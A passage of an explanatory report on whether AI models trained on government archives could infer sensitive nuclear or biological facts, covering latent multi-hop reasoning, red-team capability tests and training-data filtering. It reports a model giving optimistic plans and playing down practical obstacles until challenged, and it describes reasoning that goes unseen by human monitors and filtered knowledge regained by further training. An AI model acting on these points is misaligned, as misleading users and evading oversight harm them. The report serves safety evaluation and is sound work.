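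One distance places the unknown city on a circle around Sydney. A distance from Santiago gives another circle, which crosses the first at no more than two points, and a third distance usually shows which point is right. The researchers added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance, which turns each circle into a band about 400 km wide. With hundreds of known cities, the bands still overlap in only a small area. The last step is recognizing that the large city in that area is Paris.

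The researchers asked the fine-tuned model which city the number stood for, without including any of the distances in the prompt or letting it reason in writing. It named the right city 56% of the time, averaged over the five cities. It could also use what it had inferred to pick a local dish from five options. The wrong options came from neighbouring countries, and the model gave the right dish a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

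The method failed on less famous places. When the hidden city was Ankara, the model answered Istanbul, even after the researchers supplied distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French town. Its earlier training had made the famous answer so likely that the new evidence did not outweigh it. The same effect might partly protect a little-known laboratory result, if a model falls back on the textbook value.

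### The other tasks

The other four tasks replaced geography with coins, arithmetic and logic.

| Task | Each training example | Hidden fact | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | A distance or direction between two places | Which city a number stands for | Right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | One toss of a named coin | The coin's bias | Often found the direction of the bias, but could not tell biased coins from fair ones |
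| Functions | One input and output of a named function | The function's rule | Stated most simple rules, such as "add 14", but struggled with more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions were in use | Poor, but better than guessing |
| Parity | Whether a sum of hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | The value of each hidden digit | 80% probability on the right value |

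The coin task shows that a model can infer a fact from evidence spread thinly across its training examples. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 tosses, and each training example contained only one. All the models preferred the answer 80%, so that answer alone did not reveal which coin a model had trained on. But models trained on the 80% coin preferred it more strongly, and the researchers could use the strength of that preference to identify the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. A tester who looks only at a model's most likely answer could miss such information.

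Treutlein and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks, leaving out the functions task because of the cost, and GPT-4 did better on all four. This suggests that the ability grows with scale, although the two models may have differed in other ways. They thought that models of the time were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

### From evidence to explanation

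Analysts often use abduction, which means reasoning from something odd to its most likely cause, as when they guess at the project behind a strange purchase order. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether language models can do this in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, using three invented chatbots. "Pangolin" always replies in German, "Albatross" gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and "Axolotl" uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of the chatbots, without any examples of their conversation. They then showed each model replies typical of one chatbot, as if the model had written them, and asked the model its name.

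GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before seeing any replies and at least 84% of the time after one or more German replies, so the 84% alone overstates the effect of the replies. It did not identify the other two chatbots from their replies, and GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the models in seven rounds on replies with a rising share of words that begin with a vowel. The GPT-4o model trained on the descriptions reached 50% after four rounds, while an otherwise identical model without them took all seven. The first model also began to call itself Axolotl more often, though this faded in later rounds. The descriptions again did not help GPT-4o mini. Imran and colleagues suspect that only larger models have this ability, but tests with three chatbots and two models are limited evidence.

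### Chaining two facts

Inferring the date of the director's party from the cake order and the hall booking took a different skill, joining one specific fact to another. This has proved surprisingly hard for models when they can't write out their reasoning. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models invented facts in separate documents, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. The models could answer questions about either fact, but they did no better than chance when they had to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born.

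A model computes each word by passing information through a stack of layers. To chain two facts without writing out the steps, it has to retrieve the first early enough that later layers can use it to find the second. The researchers tried forcing the model to store the facts in the right order, but this did not help, so layer order is not the whole explanation.

The models did succeed when they could write out their reasoning, because they could then read their first answer. They also succeeded without writing it out if both facts were in the same training document or prompt, or if they had learned one of the facts in their original training. This last exception matters for archives because a new fact from a laboratory report often becomes revealing only when combined with textbook science, which the model already has. Combining new facts from two different reports is harder.

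Karmim and colleagues found a similar limit in models they trained on invented biographies. The best model correctly answered 78% of new two-step questions about people who had appeared in combined statements during training, such as one giving the birthday of someone's closest friend. For people who had appeared only in separate statements, accuracy was at most 2% in all nine training formats the researchers used. The largest model had 774 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

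### What stronger models can do

Tests in 2026 show that leading models have become much better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) used questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The questions combined unrelated subjects so that models were unlikely to have memorised the answers. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions and 3.9% of the three-step questions correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34% when given meaningless extra text that allowed it to do more computation. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions.

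By September, the limit had risen again. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani estimated from an informal test of 24 questions that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could manage about four or five reasoning steps, against two or three for the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Belgrade's airport is named after an inventor, and one question required the model to name the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. Astra's score fell to 70% when the question described Belgrade only as the capital farthest down the Danube, and to 20% when it also described the Danube only as the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace. Sol scored zero on both versions. Subramani suspects that Astra benefits from a looped design, which sends information through the same layers more than once.

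A model's ability to combine two facts may depend less than it once did on the kind of fact that links them. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025) reported that the best models succeeded 80% of the time when the linking fact was a country but only 5% when it was a year. Almost all of Greenblatt's questions pass through a number, yet Gemini 3 Pro answered most of the two-step ones. Laboratory records are full of numbers, so difficulty with numerical links would have provided some protection against inferences from them.

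These results do not necessarily contradict those from small models. Many web pages combine facts about chemical elements or Nobel laureates, while none may do so for an obscure test sample. Silent chaining also differs from the inference in the unknown-city experiment, where a model drew on thousands of weak clues, so progress in one does not prove equal progress in the other.

All these tests understate the risk of leaks because they ban written reasoning. Researchers impose the ban to learn what a model could do without a human monitor seeing it, but an ordinary user has no reason to do so. Even the models that Balesni and colleagues tested could usually combine two invented facts when they wrote out the steps.

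### Trained-in and supplied knowledge

Whether a model does better with knowledge in its weights or in its prompt depends on the task. Treutlein and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the training examples in a prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them. It did worse than the fine-tuned model on all five tasks and essentially failed the ones on cities, coins and parity. Fine-tuning used far more examples, but this was probably not the main reason for the gap, since going from 10 to 200 examples in the prompt made little difference. Newer models did better from a prompt, though GPT-4o still fell short of fine-tuning on the cities task. The researchers chose tasks that would show off inference from training, and they did not let the model reason in writing about the examples.

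Claude models have chained facts more reliably when given them in the prompt than when recalling them from memory. Greenblatt gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tables of every possible answer at each step. With the question and tables repeated in the prompt, it answered two- and three-step questions perfectly and four-step questions correctly more than 75% of the time, without writing out its reasoning. From memory, the slightly better Opus 4 had managed only 31% on two-step questions. The tables made the task easier because the model only had to match entries, but a well-indexed archive would help in much the same way.

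So training seems better suited to gathering thousands of weak clues, and reading documents in a prompt seems better suited to joining a few specific facts. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a prompt can hold only a limited amount of text. A model cannot read eighty years of reports at once, but it can be trained on all of them.

### From puzzles to laboratory records

Laboratory archives are messier than any of these experiments, but random errors give less protection than one might hope, because averaging reduces them. A random error of up to 200 km either way has a standard deviation of about 115 km, and the average of *n* independent readings has a standard error of 115/√*n* km, which is under 12 km for 100 readings. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the readings share. If a faulty instrument makes every distance 150 km too long, the average will be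 150 km too long, however many readings there are. Old laboratory data probably contain both kinds of error.

Irrelevant text does not reliably prevent a model from learning sensitive information either. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that sufficiently large models, trained for long enough, learned to predict text better from unfiltered web pages than from filtered ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that models can learn from short passages inside longer documents, so they may still pick up one revealing sentence in a dull report. Neither result concerns whether models can combine scattered clues. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) is more reassuring on that question. Its largest models, with 8 billion parameters, were only beginning to solve simple two-step puzzles without writing out their reasoning, and 500 tokens of background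 text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

Missing records are probably a bigger obstacle. The Paris experiment supplied about 5,000 statements on one hidden fact, while an archive might contain three relevant pages among millions. But removing the text that supports a fact does not always stop a model from answering correctly about it. *Under the Influence* removed the text that supported its test facts from Wikipedia and trained a new model on the rest. The original model had learned only 261 facts that the new one had not. The new model may have drawn on indirect evidence or guessed well, since the questions were multiple choice.

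An experimenter also knows the hidden fact and can ask about it directly. Someone questioning an archive-trained model would have to know what to ask and then decide whether to believe the answer. If the model outputs Istanbul when the truth is Ankara, the output doesn't show the error, and in laboratory science the only check may be an expensive experiment.

No published experiment seems to have used protected science. A successful one in the nuclear field would produce Restricted Data, so its results would probably stay secret. The lack of public evidence is therefore a poor guide to whether officials have investigated the question or what they found.

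### Agents that search and calculate

An AI agent with access to the distance records could avoid most of the limits on inference inside the weights. It could search for "City 50337", copy each distance into a table and write a short program to find the point *x* that minimises Σ(*d*ᵢ − *D*(*x*, *c*ᵢ))², where *d*ᵢ is the recorded distance to city *c*ᵢ and *D*(*x*, *c*ᵢ) is the actual distance from *x* to that city. The agent could then look up the point on a map. This method should also get Ankara right, because Ankara is about 350 km from Istanbul and the calculation does not depend on which city is more famous.

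Such an agent works more like the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment, who read the literature and ran calculations, than like a model answering from memory. It can work through far more material than fits in one prompt by keeping notes and rereading them. If a page is missing, it can look for another copy or for a public source outside the archive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that can do online research, analyse scientific data, and install and test software. These are the separate skills involved, but OpenAI was describing general office and research work, not a test on scientific archives.

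Leaving an archive out of training would therefore not prevent the inference if an agent could still read the records. But the agent would leave a trail of searches, opened documents and programs, which an administrator could inspect for signs that someone is piecing together sensitive information. This works only while the agent runs on the government's own system, and anyone who has downloaded the released records can run an agent on them elsewhere.

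## What do public tests show about models' sensitive knowledge?

Researchers who study inference use harmless stand-ins for sensitive facts, such as renamed cities. Governments and AI companies also test models directly on sensitive subjects, but they publish far more detailed results for biology than for nuclear or materials knowledge. Most nuclear results are secret, and public tests of sensitive materials knowledge are hard to find.

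Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them, so a low test score may only mean that the model refused to share what it knows. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes the biosecurity group's tests of an OpenAI model on biology prompts. The model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%, and it responded correctly to 99% of the safe ones. These figures measure how well the safeguards work, but not how useful the model's answers to the other 34% of high-risk prompts would have been. Testers who want to know what a model can do therefore often ask the company for a version without safeguards.

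### Nuclear tests behind closed doors

Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported in November that NNSA staff were red teaming Anthropic's Claude, which means deliberately trying to get harmful answers out of it. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, told Axios that there was "a national security imperative" in such tests.

Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy at Anthropic, later told Wired that the company had put a leading version of Claude into a Top Secret computing environment for the NNSA. The agency then tested later versions, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, which reposted the Wired article. After a year of red teaming, Anthropic and the agency began to develop safeguards together, including a classifier for nuclear conversations. None of these accounts gives a score, a baseline or a conclusion about what Claude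 knew.

There are good reasons for the secrecy. To grade an answer about weapon design, a tester has to know the right answer, which is often Restricted Data. The questions alone would show what the government most wants to protect, and an adversary could use a table of scores to choose a model. A company can't easily run these tests by itself, because a correct answer might be information that its staff have no right to possess.

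The NNSA could still publish a one-line verdict on a model without revealing the details. The public eventually learned that experts thought the design from the Nth Country Experiment was workable, even though the details of the experiment stayed secret. However, a verdict of "dangerous" would also show people seeking weapons information which model to use.

A public presidential order once backed the tests. In a national security memorandum of October 2024, President Biden directed the Department of Energy, acting mainly through the NNSA, to seek within 120 days the ability to test AI models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks. The memorandum called for classified and unclassified tests, some using Restricted Data, and for both automated questions and human red teaming.

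That order no longer applies. President Trump signed a replacement on 5 June 2026, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds the earlier memorandum "and associated guidance". The new memorandum is mostly about getting AI into military and intelligence work faster. It directs agencies to help willing companies secure their most advanced AI, possibly through joint red-team exercises, but its public text does not require tests for nuclear risks. A classified annex, due by early September, might require them. On 2 June, Trump had also signed an order setting up a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of advanced models.

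The government was still testing models a month before the change. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that arranges such tests, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* mentions more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies advise through a taskforce. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, that taskforce put the 2024 memorandum into effect. The announcement contains no results and does not specify how many of these evaluations, if any, covered nuclear knowledge.

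In late February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology, which includes Claude. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, pointed out that the NNSA's joint project with the company might suffer.

The system cards that companies publish to describe a new model's abilities and risks add little. The 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 had a section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but the tests in it were about biology. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, has no nuclear section. So outsiders can be fairly sure that the government has tested some leading models for nuclear knowledge, but they can't tell how well the models did.

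### What biological tools could do in 2025

Biology has no born-secret rule, so companies and researchers can publish much more. In the main official study, the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), an expert committee examined what AI tools trained on biological data add to what someone could do without them.

The committee judged that existing tools could design simple biomolecules, including toxins, but that the harm would probably stay local. Tools might predict some features related to how dangerous a known pathogen is, but they lacked enough data to do this well. No available tool could design a new virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train such a tool. These findings describe the tools of early 2025 and may already be out of date.

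The committee thought AI helped most with ideas and designs. Someone still had to make and test the designs, and the tools did not necessarily make that easier, though the committee expected that better automated laboratories might. This view is close to the tacit-knowledge argument, except that the committee thought engineers could lower the barrier.

### Models against virologists

General-purpose language models do well on written tests of virology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the most detailed recent results. The two are the same model, offered to the public as Fable with stronger safeguards and to vetted users as Mythos with weaker ones. For several tests, Anthropic used an earlier version without safeguards because refusals would have lowered the scores.

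| Test | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22% | 58% |
| Two long virology planning tasks | Anthropic's threshold of 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Red teaming by biology experts | A scale of helpfulness from 0 to 4 | Median of 2 |
| Planning a defence against a crop disease | Specialists and non-specialists, all using the model | Specialists slightly ahead |

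The model's score on the multiple-choice test, which SecureBio built with the Center for AI Safety, was more than two and a half times the experts' average of 22%. But people with that score can evidently work as virologists, so the test must leave out a lot of what they know. Small differences between models also mean little. When Anthropic recently updated the software that runs the test, Claude Opus 5 dropped from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, reversing their order.

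Another weakness of automated tests is that nobody makes what the model designs. Anthropic plans to retire a test about the checks DNA suppliers run on orders, because the company is increasingly unsure that a passing design would work biologically.

### Do models help beginners?

A model that outscores experts on multiple-choice tests might still be of little use to a beginner. Researchers usually check this with a controlled trial, in which one group gets the model and another does not.

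Suppose researchers randomly split 40 people who have never repaired a watch into two groups of 20. Everyone can search the internet, and one group can also use the model. If 5 people succeed without the model and 10 succeed with it, the success rate doubles from 25% to 50%. But the standard error of that difference is √(0.25 × 0.75/20 + 0.5 × 0.5/20), or about 15 percentage points, so a gap of 25 points could be luck. The trial also shows less about practical skill if the participants only write a repair plan, since a good plan does not prove that they could open the watch without breaking it.

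Anthropic ran trials of this type in 2025 on planning to acquire biological weapons. According to its *System card* (2025), Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for concern, and it released the model with stricter safeguards. OpenAI similarly rated its ChatGPT agent as high-risk in biology that year, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

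Both companies were being cautious, so their decisions are weak evidence that beginners had become dangerous. The 2026 card is less consistent on this point. In the summary, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. In the detailed section, it says that it is difficult to tell with full confidence whether a model passes that threshold, and that it treats the model as if it does.

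The red teaming suggests why beginners might struggle. Mythos 5.1 gave optimistic plans and reassured users about practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Some of its figures were guesses, and others were wrong by a factor of ten or more. People who knew the subject tended to catch these errors, while others carried them forward. Anthropic also asked its science fellows to attempt a design, and they found they needed their existing expertise to ask useful questions.

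### Do they help experts?

Anthropic has a higher threshold for models that could stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. In June 2026 it decided Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups.

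It reached the same decision about Mythos 5.1 in September. No expert rated the model equal to a world-leading specialist. Two of the chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but another gave it zero out of four, so the ratings depend heavily on the rater.

The crop-disease exercise is more worrying. Five teams, each with a biologist and a person skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best non-specialist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But every team had access to it, so the exercise compares specialists with non-specialists and gives little evidence of what the model contributed.

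An outside review by MCNAIR noted that Anthropic's newest automated test for the higher threshold dated from May 2026. In that test, the model designs RNA sequences, and Anthropic compares its results with those of 57 people recruited from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. This comparison is much stronger evidence than an expert's impression of how helpful a chatbot was.

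The November card for Mythos 5.2 reports two more exercises, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth elements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. The teams had 16 hours, or about two working days, which implies that the model made them seven or eight times faster. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which technical details mattered.

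Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had probably not crossed the higher threshold, but complained that Anthropic had not said clearly what result would count as crossing it. The complaint is fair, because scores have risen from one model to the next, and without a stated limit each rise can look too small to matter.

### Materials: plans without tests

The Department of Energy wants AI to speed up the discovery, production and approval of materials for the nuclear deterrent. Simulations would screen candidate materials, robotic laboratories would test them, and software would assemble the evidence that officials need to approve them. The department expects AI agents to shorten one development process from months to days. A separate civilian challenge aims at "inverse design", in which a user specifies the desired properties and the AI proposes a material.

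The NNSA is responsible for the work on deterrence and would have little reason to publish the results of any tests of what the models know. Outside the NNSA, it is not obvious what a test should cover. A virology test can draw on a fairly well-known list of dangerous subjects, but whether a fact about an alloy is sensitive depends on its use and sometimes on the conditions of measurement. The people who know which facts are sensitive mostly cannot say which ones are, and a public list of sensitive properties would itself be the type of association or compilation that classifiers look for.

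The threat from sensitive materials knowledge is also harder to describe than the threat from biological weapons. Companies test for biological weapons because a small group might cause a disaster with one. A better alloy mostly helps a state that already has factories, and the skill used to develop it also helps to make batteries and turbines. Companies are therefore unlikely to test for sensitive materials knowledge. The September card reports the model's general ability in organic chemistry and protein design, but lists no test of this kind.

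Much of the risk may not involve language. A model trained on simulation data could predict a protected property accurately without being able to answer written questions about it. To detect this, testers would have to compare its predictions with secret measurements. Poor chatbot scores on written questions about materials would therefore be weak evidence that the risk is low.

### What would an archive add?

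None of these results shows how much government archives contribute to a model's knowledge. The models that companies test were already trained on much of the open literature. Anthropic, for example, trained Mythos 5.1 on public web pages, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. A report that a laboratory put online years ago may already be in the training data.

This is a reason to expect a small effect. Training on a report again might help a model remember it, but the report would not be new. The basic science of the first nuclear weapons is 80 years old, and much of it is public. If a model already outscores virologists on written questions, training on a few thousand more papers may not change its score much.

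But the Genesis Mission is meant to use records that are not online, including paper notes, operating data and simulations. In biology, the National Academies committee thought new data was the best early sign of a new ability. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, learned from about 200,000 structures that scientists had measured experimentally and stored in one standard format. Few other biological datasets are as good. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on the committee's report, calls this shortage "actually reassuring" because models can't gain some worrying abilities without the right data. There is less reason for reassurance if a programme fills such gaps.

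The committee wanted agencies to build more public datasets for AI, not stop collecting data, and to watch what each dataset made possible. Under its "if-then" strategy, officials would decide in advance that if a certain dataset is assembled, they will test models for a certain ability. For example, if someone assembled data linking the genomes of viruses to the harm those viruses do, officials would check whether models could predict that harm.

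Training on an archive might also help models where they are now weakest. Experts found that Mythos 5.1 guessed at quantities and understated practical obstacles. Records of real experiments, including failed ones, could correct some of those guesses. They would probably help less with the model's poor judgement about which ideas are new or important.

### The comparison that would answer the question

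The direct way to measure an archive's effect is to train the same model with and without it. Engineers would take two identical copies of a model and train one further on the archive and the other on an equal amount of ordinary published science, since otherwise any difference might come from the extra training alone. They would also have to search the model's original training data for archive documents and, if there were many, start from a model trained without them.

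Cleared testers would then put the same questions to both models, with safeguards removed. Suppose that out of 500 questions, the archive model correctly answers 40 that the other model misses, and the other model correctly answers 20 that the archive model misses. The archive has raised the score by 20/500, or 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about √60/500, or 1.5 points. So the archive probably made a difference, but a fairly small one.

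If one of those 40 answers is a serious secret and the rest are trivial, a 4-point rise in the average understates the danger. Testers would need to examine each answer and, where they could, retrain the model without particular records to see which ones the answer depended on. This would show whether a reviewer had missed a document, several harmless records had together revealed the answer, or the model had become better at the science.

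The test should also allow for search, because an AI agent can read released records without any training on them. These invented scores show how much this could matter:

| | Cannot search the archive | Can search the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained on the archive | 40% | 55% |
| Trained on the archive | 52% | 57% |

Training on the archive adds 12 points when the model cannot search, but only 2 when it can. With results like these, keeping the archive out of training would achieve little unless the government also restricted who could read it. If training still added 12 points for a model that could search, the decision to train would matter much more.

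Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for sensitive knowledge. Among models trained on an archive, NukeLM, the Pacific Northwest model from 2021, comes closest, but its developers measured only how well it sorted papers, and the abstracts they added were already public. *Under the Influence* made a similar comparison by removing text from Wikipedia instead of adding an archive.

The Department of Energy is well placed to do the experiment, since it has the archive, the computers and people cleared to grade the answers. It could keep the questions secret and publish only the size of the difference. It could also start with harmless facts that have never been online, such as the pipe corrosion rates in the 1987 report. If the archive model learned few of these, that would be mildly reassuring about obscure secrets too, but if it learned most of them, reviewers would have to assume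 that it had also learned any secrets they had missed.

The department would have to repeat the experiment with each new generation of models to see whether the archive's contribution had grown or shrunk. A stronger model may already know more of what the archive contains, which would reduce that contribution, but it may also be better at combining scattered records, which would increase it.

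## Does leaving sensitive data out of training work?

Researchers have tested data filtering, which means removing selected material before training, on certain kinds of web text and biological data. Models trained on the filtered data generally knew less about the removed subject than models trained on the full data, but almost as much about everything else. A government archive would be harder to filter because its sensitive and ordinary records can look very similar.

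### A filtering pipeline, step by step

The most detailed public account comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build open-weight language models with little knowledge of biological threats. As a proxy for dangerous material, they used closely related biology that is fairly harmless in itself.

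The researchers first used a language model to search about 15,000 papers containing proxy knowledge for technical terms that rarely appear in everyday writing. In a second pass, the model dropped terms with little bearing on biological risk. To exclude words that all biologists use, the researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances in their sample of biology papers were in proxy papers. The final list had 6,178 terms.

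A program then searched about 410 million web documents for these terms and flagged those containing at least two for a closer look. The rest, about 92%, went straight into the training data. Searching for words takes very little computing, so doing this first saves a lot later.

The remaining 8% went to a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to recognise proxy documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the researchers had another model rewrite some of them as lectures, articles and exams to help the classifier recognise the same facts in other forms. The classifier scores each document between 0 and 1, and the researchers remove those above a chosen cut-off. In a smaller collection with more science in it, lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.01 raised the share of documents removed from 2% to 5%.

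Finally, they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on the unfiltered data and others on filtered versions. They filtered some versions with both steps and removed everything the term list flagged from others. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models did not do worse simply because they were trained on less text.

Building and running the filter added less than 1% to the computing that training required. Training from scratch takes much more computing, but it is necessary because filtering doesn't remove what an existing model has already learned. The Genesis Mission plans to adapt commercial models. Filtering the archive would limit what these models learn from it, but they would keep what they had already learned from the web.

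### What the filtered models did not learn

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on proxy knowledge. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. But always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard set of questions, so the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they presented each answer separately, measured the probability the model assigned to each, and took the most probable one as its choice.

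| | Unfiltered | Term list only | Term list and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy knowledge, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| Proxy knowledge, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25.7% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.4% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They did somewhat better when the options were shown, perhaps because they could rule out implausible ones. General ability barely changed, but these models were weak even for 2025. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered model got about half of the original questions right, so the results may not hold for a leading model.

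Anthropic got a smaller effect from a filter for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is closer to what governments want to protect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reported that accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's lead over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, ordinary science or coding. The test gave one combined score, so it does not show whether the filter removed any nuclear knowledge.

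Filtering may also suit some kinds of learning better than others. Researchers who filtered out toxic language found that their models sometimes became less resistant to manipulation by users. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that only a few documents contain, but not for general tendencies. By that reasoning, filtering would work well for an unusual measurement in an archive but poorly for general skill in metallurgy, which a model can learn from thousands of harmless documents.

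### Relearning and looking things up

Anyone can train an open-weight model further, so filtering its training data achieves little if the model can quickly learn what was left out. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of proxy material. The models substantially resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights), more than ten times the resistance the researchers got from safeguards added after training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that actively suppressing a subject during training made it even harder to relearn.

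O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power, since the proxy documents and test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. A published archive would weaken that protection, because the government would already have collected and digitised the material.

They also tried adding papers that a language model had rewritten to contain false biology. This did not make the filter work better, and it often raised the models' scores on proxy questions. The researchers suspect that even false text familiarised the models with biological concepts, which helped them exploit clues in the questions.

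Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied with a question. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when the summary came with the question. A filtered model would likewise be able to use a sensitive report that the Genesis platform retrieved for a user.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find a document could also read it without a model's help. This is reassuring if the document states the sensitive fact plainly and the reader understands it, but less so if a beginner needs an explanation or the model can connect the document with several others.

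### Leaving viruses out of biological models

Developers have already filtered the training data of biological models that anyone can download. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. Its developers left out pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms because of ethical and safety concerns, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains*. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded viral sequences and select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates especially tightly, according to *Protein Set Transformer*.

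*The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that the omission weakened Evo 2's predictions about human viruses. It is hard to tell by how much, because we do not know how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, as Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The evidence is clearer for ESM3-open, which became substantially worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, with little loss on other proteins.

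Maiwald and colleagues published a more systematic test in October 2026. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the models learned by guessing hidden amino acids in the chain.

The team used four filters, each removing everything the narrower ones removed and more. The narrowest removed proteins from viruses that infect humans. The next covered viruses that infect any eukaryote, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, and the third covered all viruses. The widest also removed non-viral proteins that closely resembled viral ones. Because of the cost, the team did not train the largest model with the two narrower filters.

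Filtering hurt the performance of larger models on viruses more than that of smaller ones. In one test, the models ranked mutations by predicted effect, and researchers scored how well the rankings matched laboratory measurements, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 no relationship. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 when all viruses were left out of training. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases. Filtering therefore removed nearly two-thirds of the benefit of a larger model on viral proteins.

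The filter's effect varied widely between virus families, which these averages don't show. In the largest model trained without viruses, retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the decline in the model's ability to predict hidden amino acids, and they were the only family whose mutation scores clearly fell. The unfiltered models had been best at retroviruses, so filtering could reduce performance most there. For some other families, mutation scores hardly changed, so the average overstates the filter's effect on them.

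In the 650-million-parameter model, the narrowest filter had more than half the effect of the widest while removing far less data. The narrowest removed 0.11% of the protein entries and raised the average −log *p* penalty on viral proteins by 0.102. The widest removed 4.8% of the entries, about 42 times as many, and raised the penalty by 0.161. When a filter removed only some viral families, the models mostly stayed good at the others, but learning from those families did not make up for the missing ones.

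Further training restored almost all of the lost performance at modest cost. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself and that controls on access to the models or the data may also be necessary. The results give some support to proposals such as Biosecurity Data Levels, which would restrict access to biological data according to its risk.

The researchers trained each model only once and used one design, which is weaker on viruses than some other protein models. Their tests measured how well the models predicted features of viral proteins, and no established method converts those scores into an estimate of the risk of harm.

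### How filters go wrong

On one set of labelled documents, the term list that O'Brien and colleagues used caught 98% of the sensitive documents (its recall), but only 44% of the documents it flagged were sensitive (its precision).

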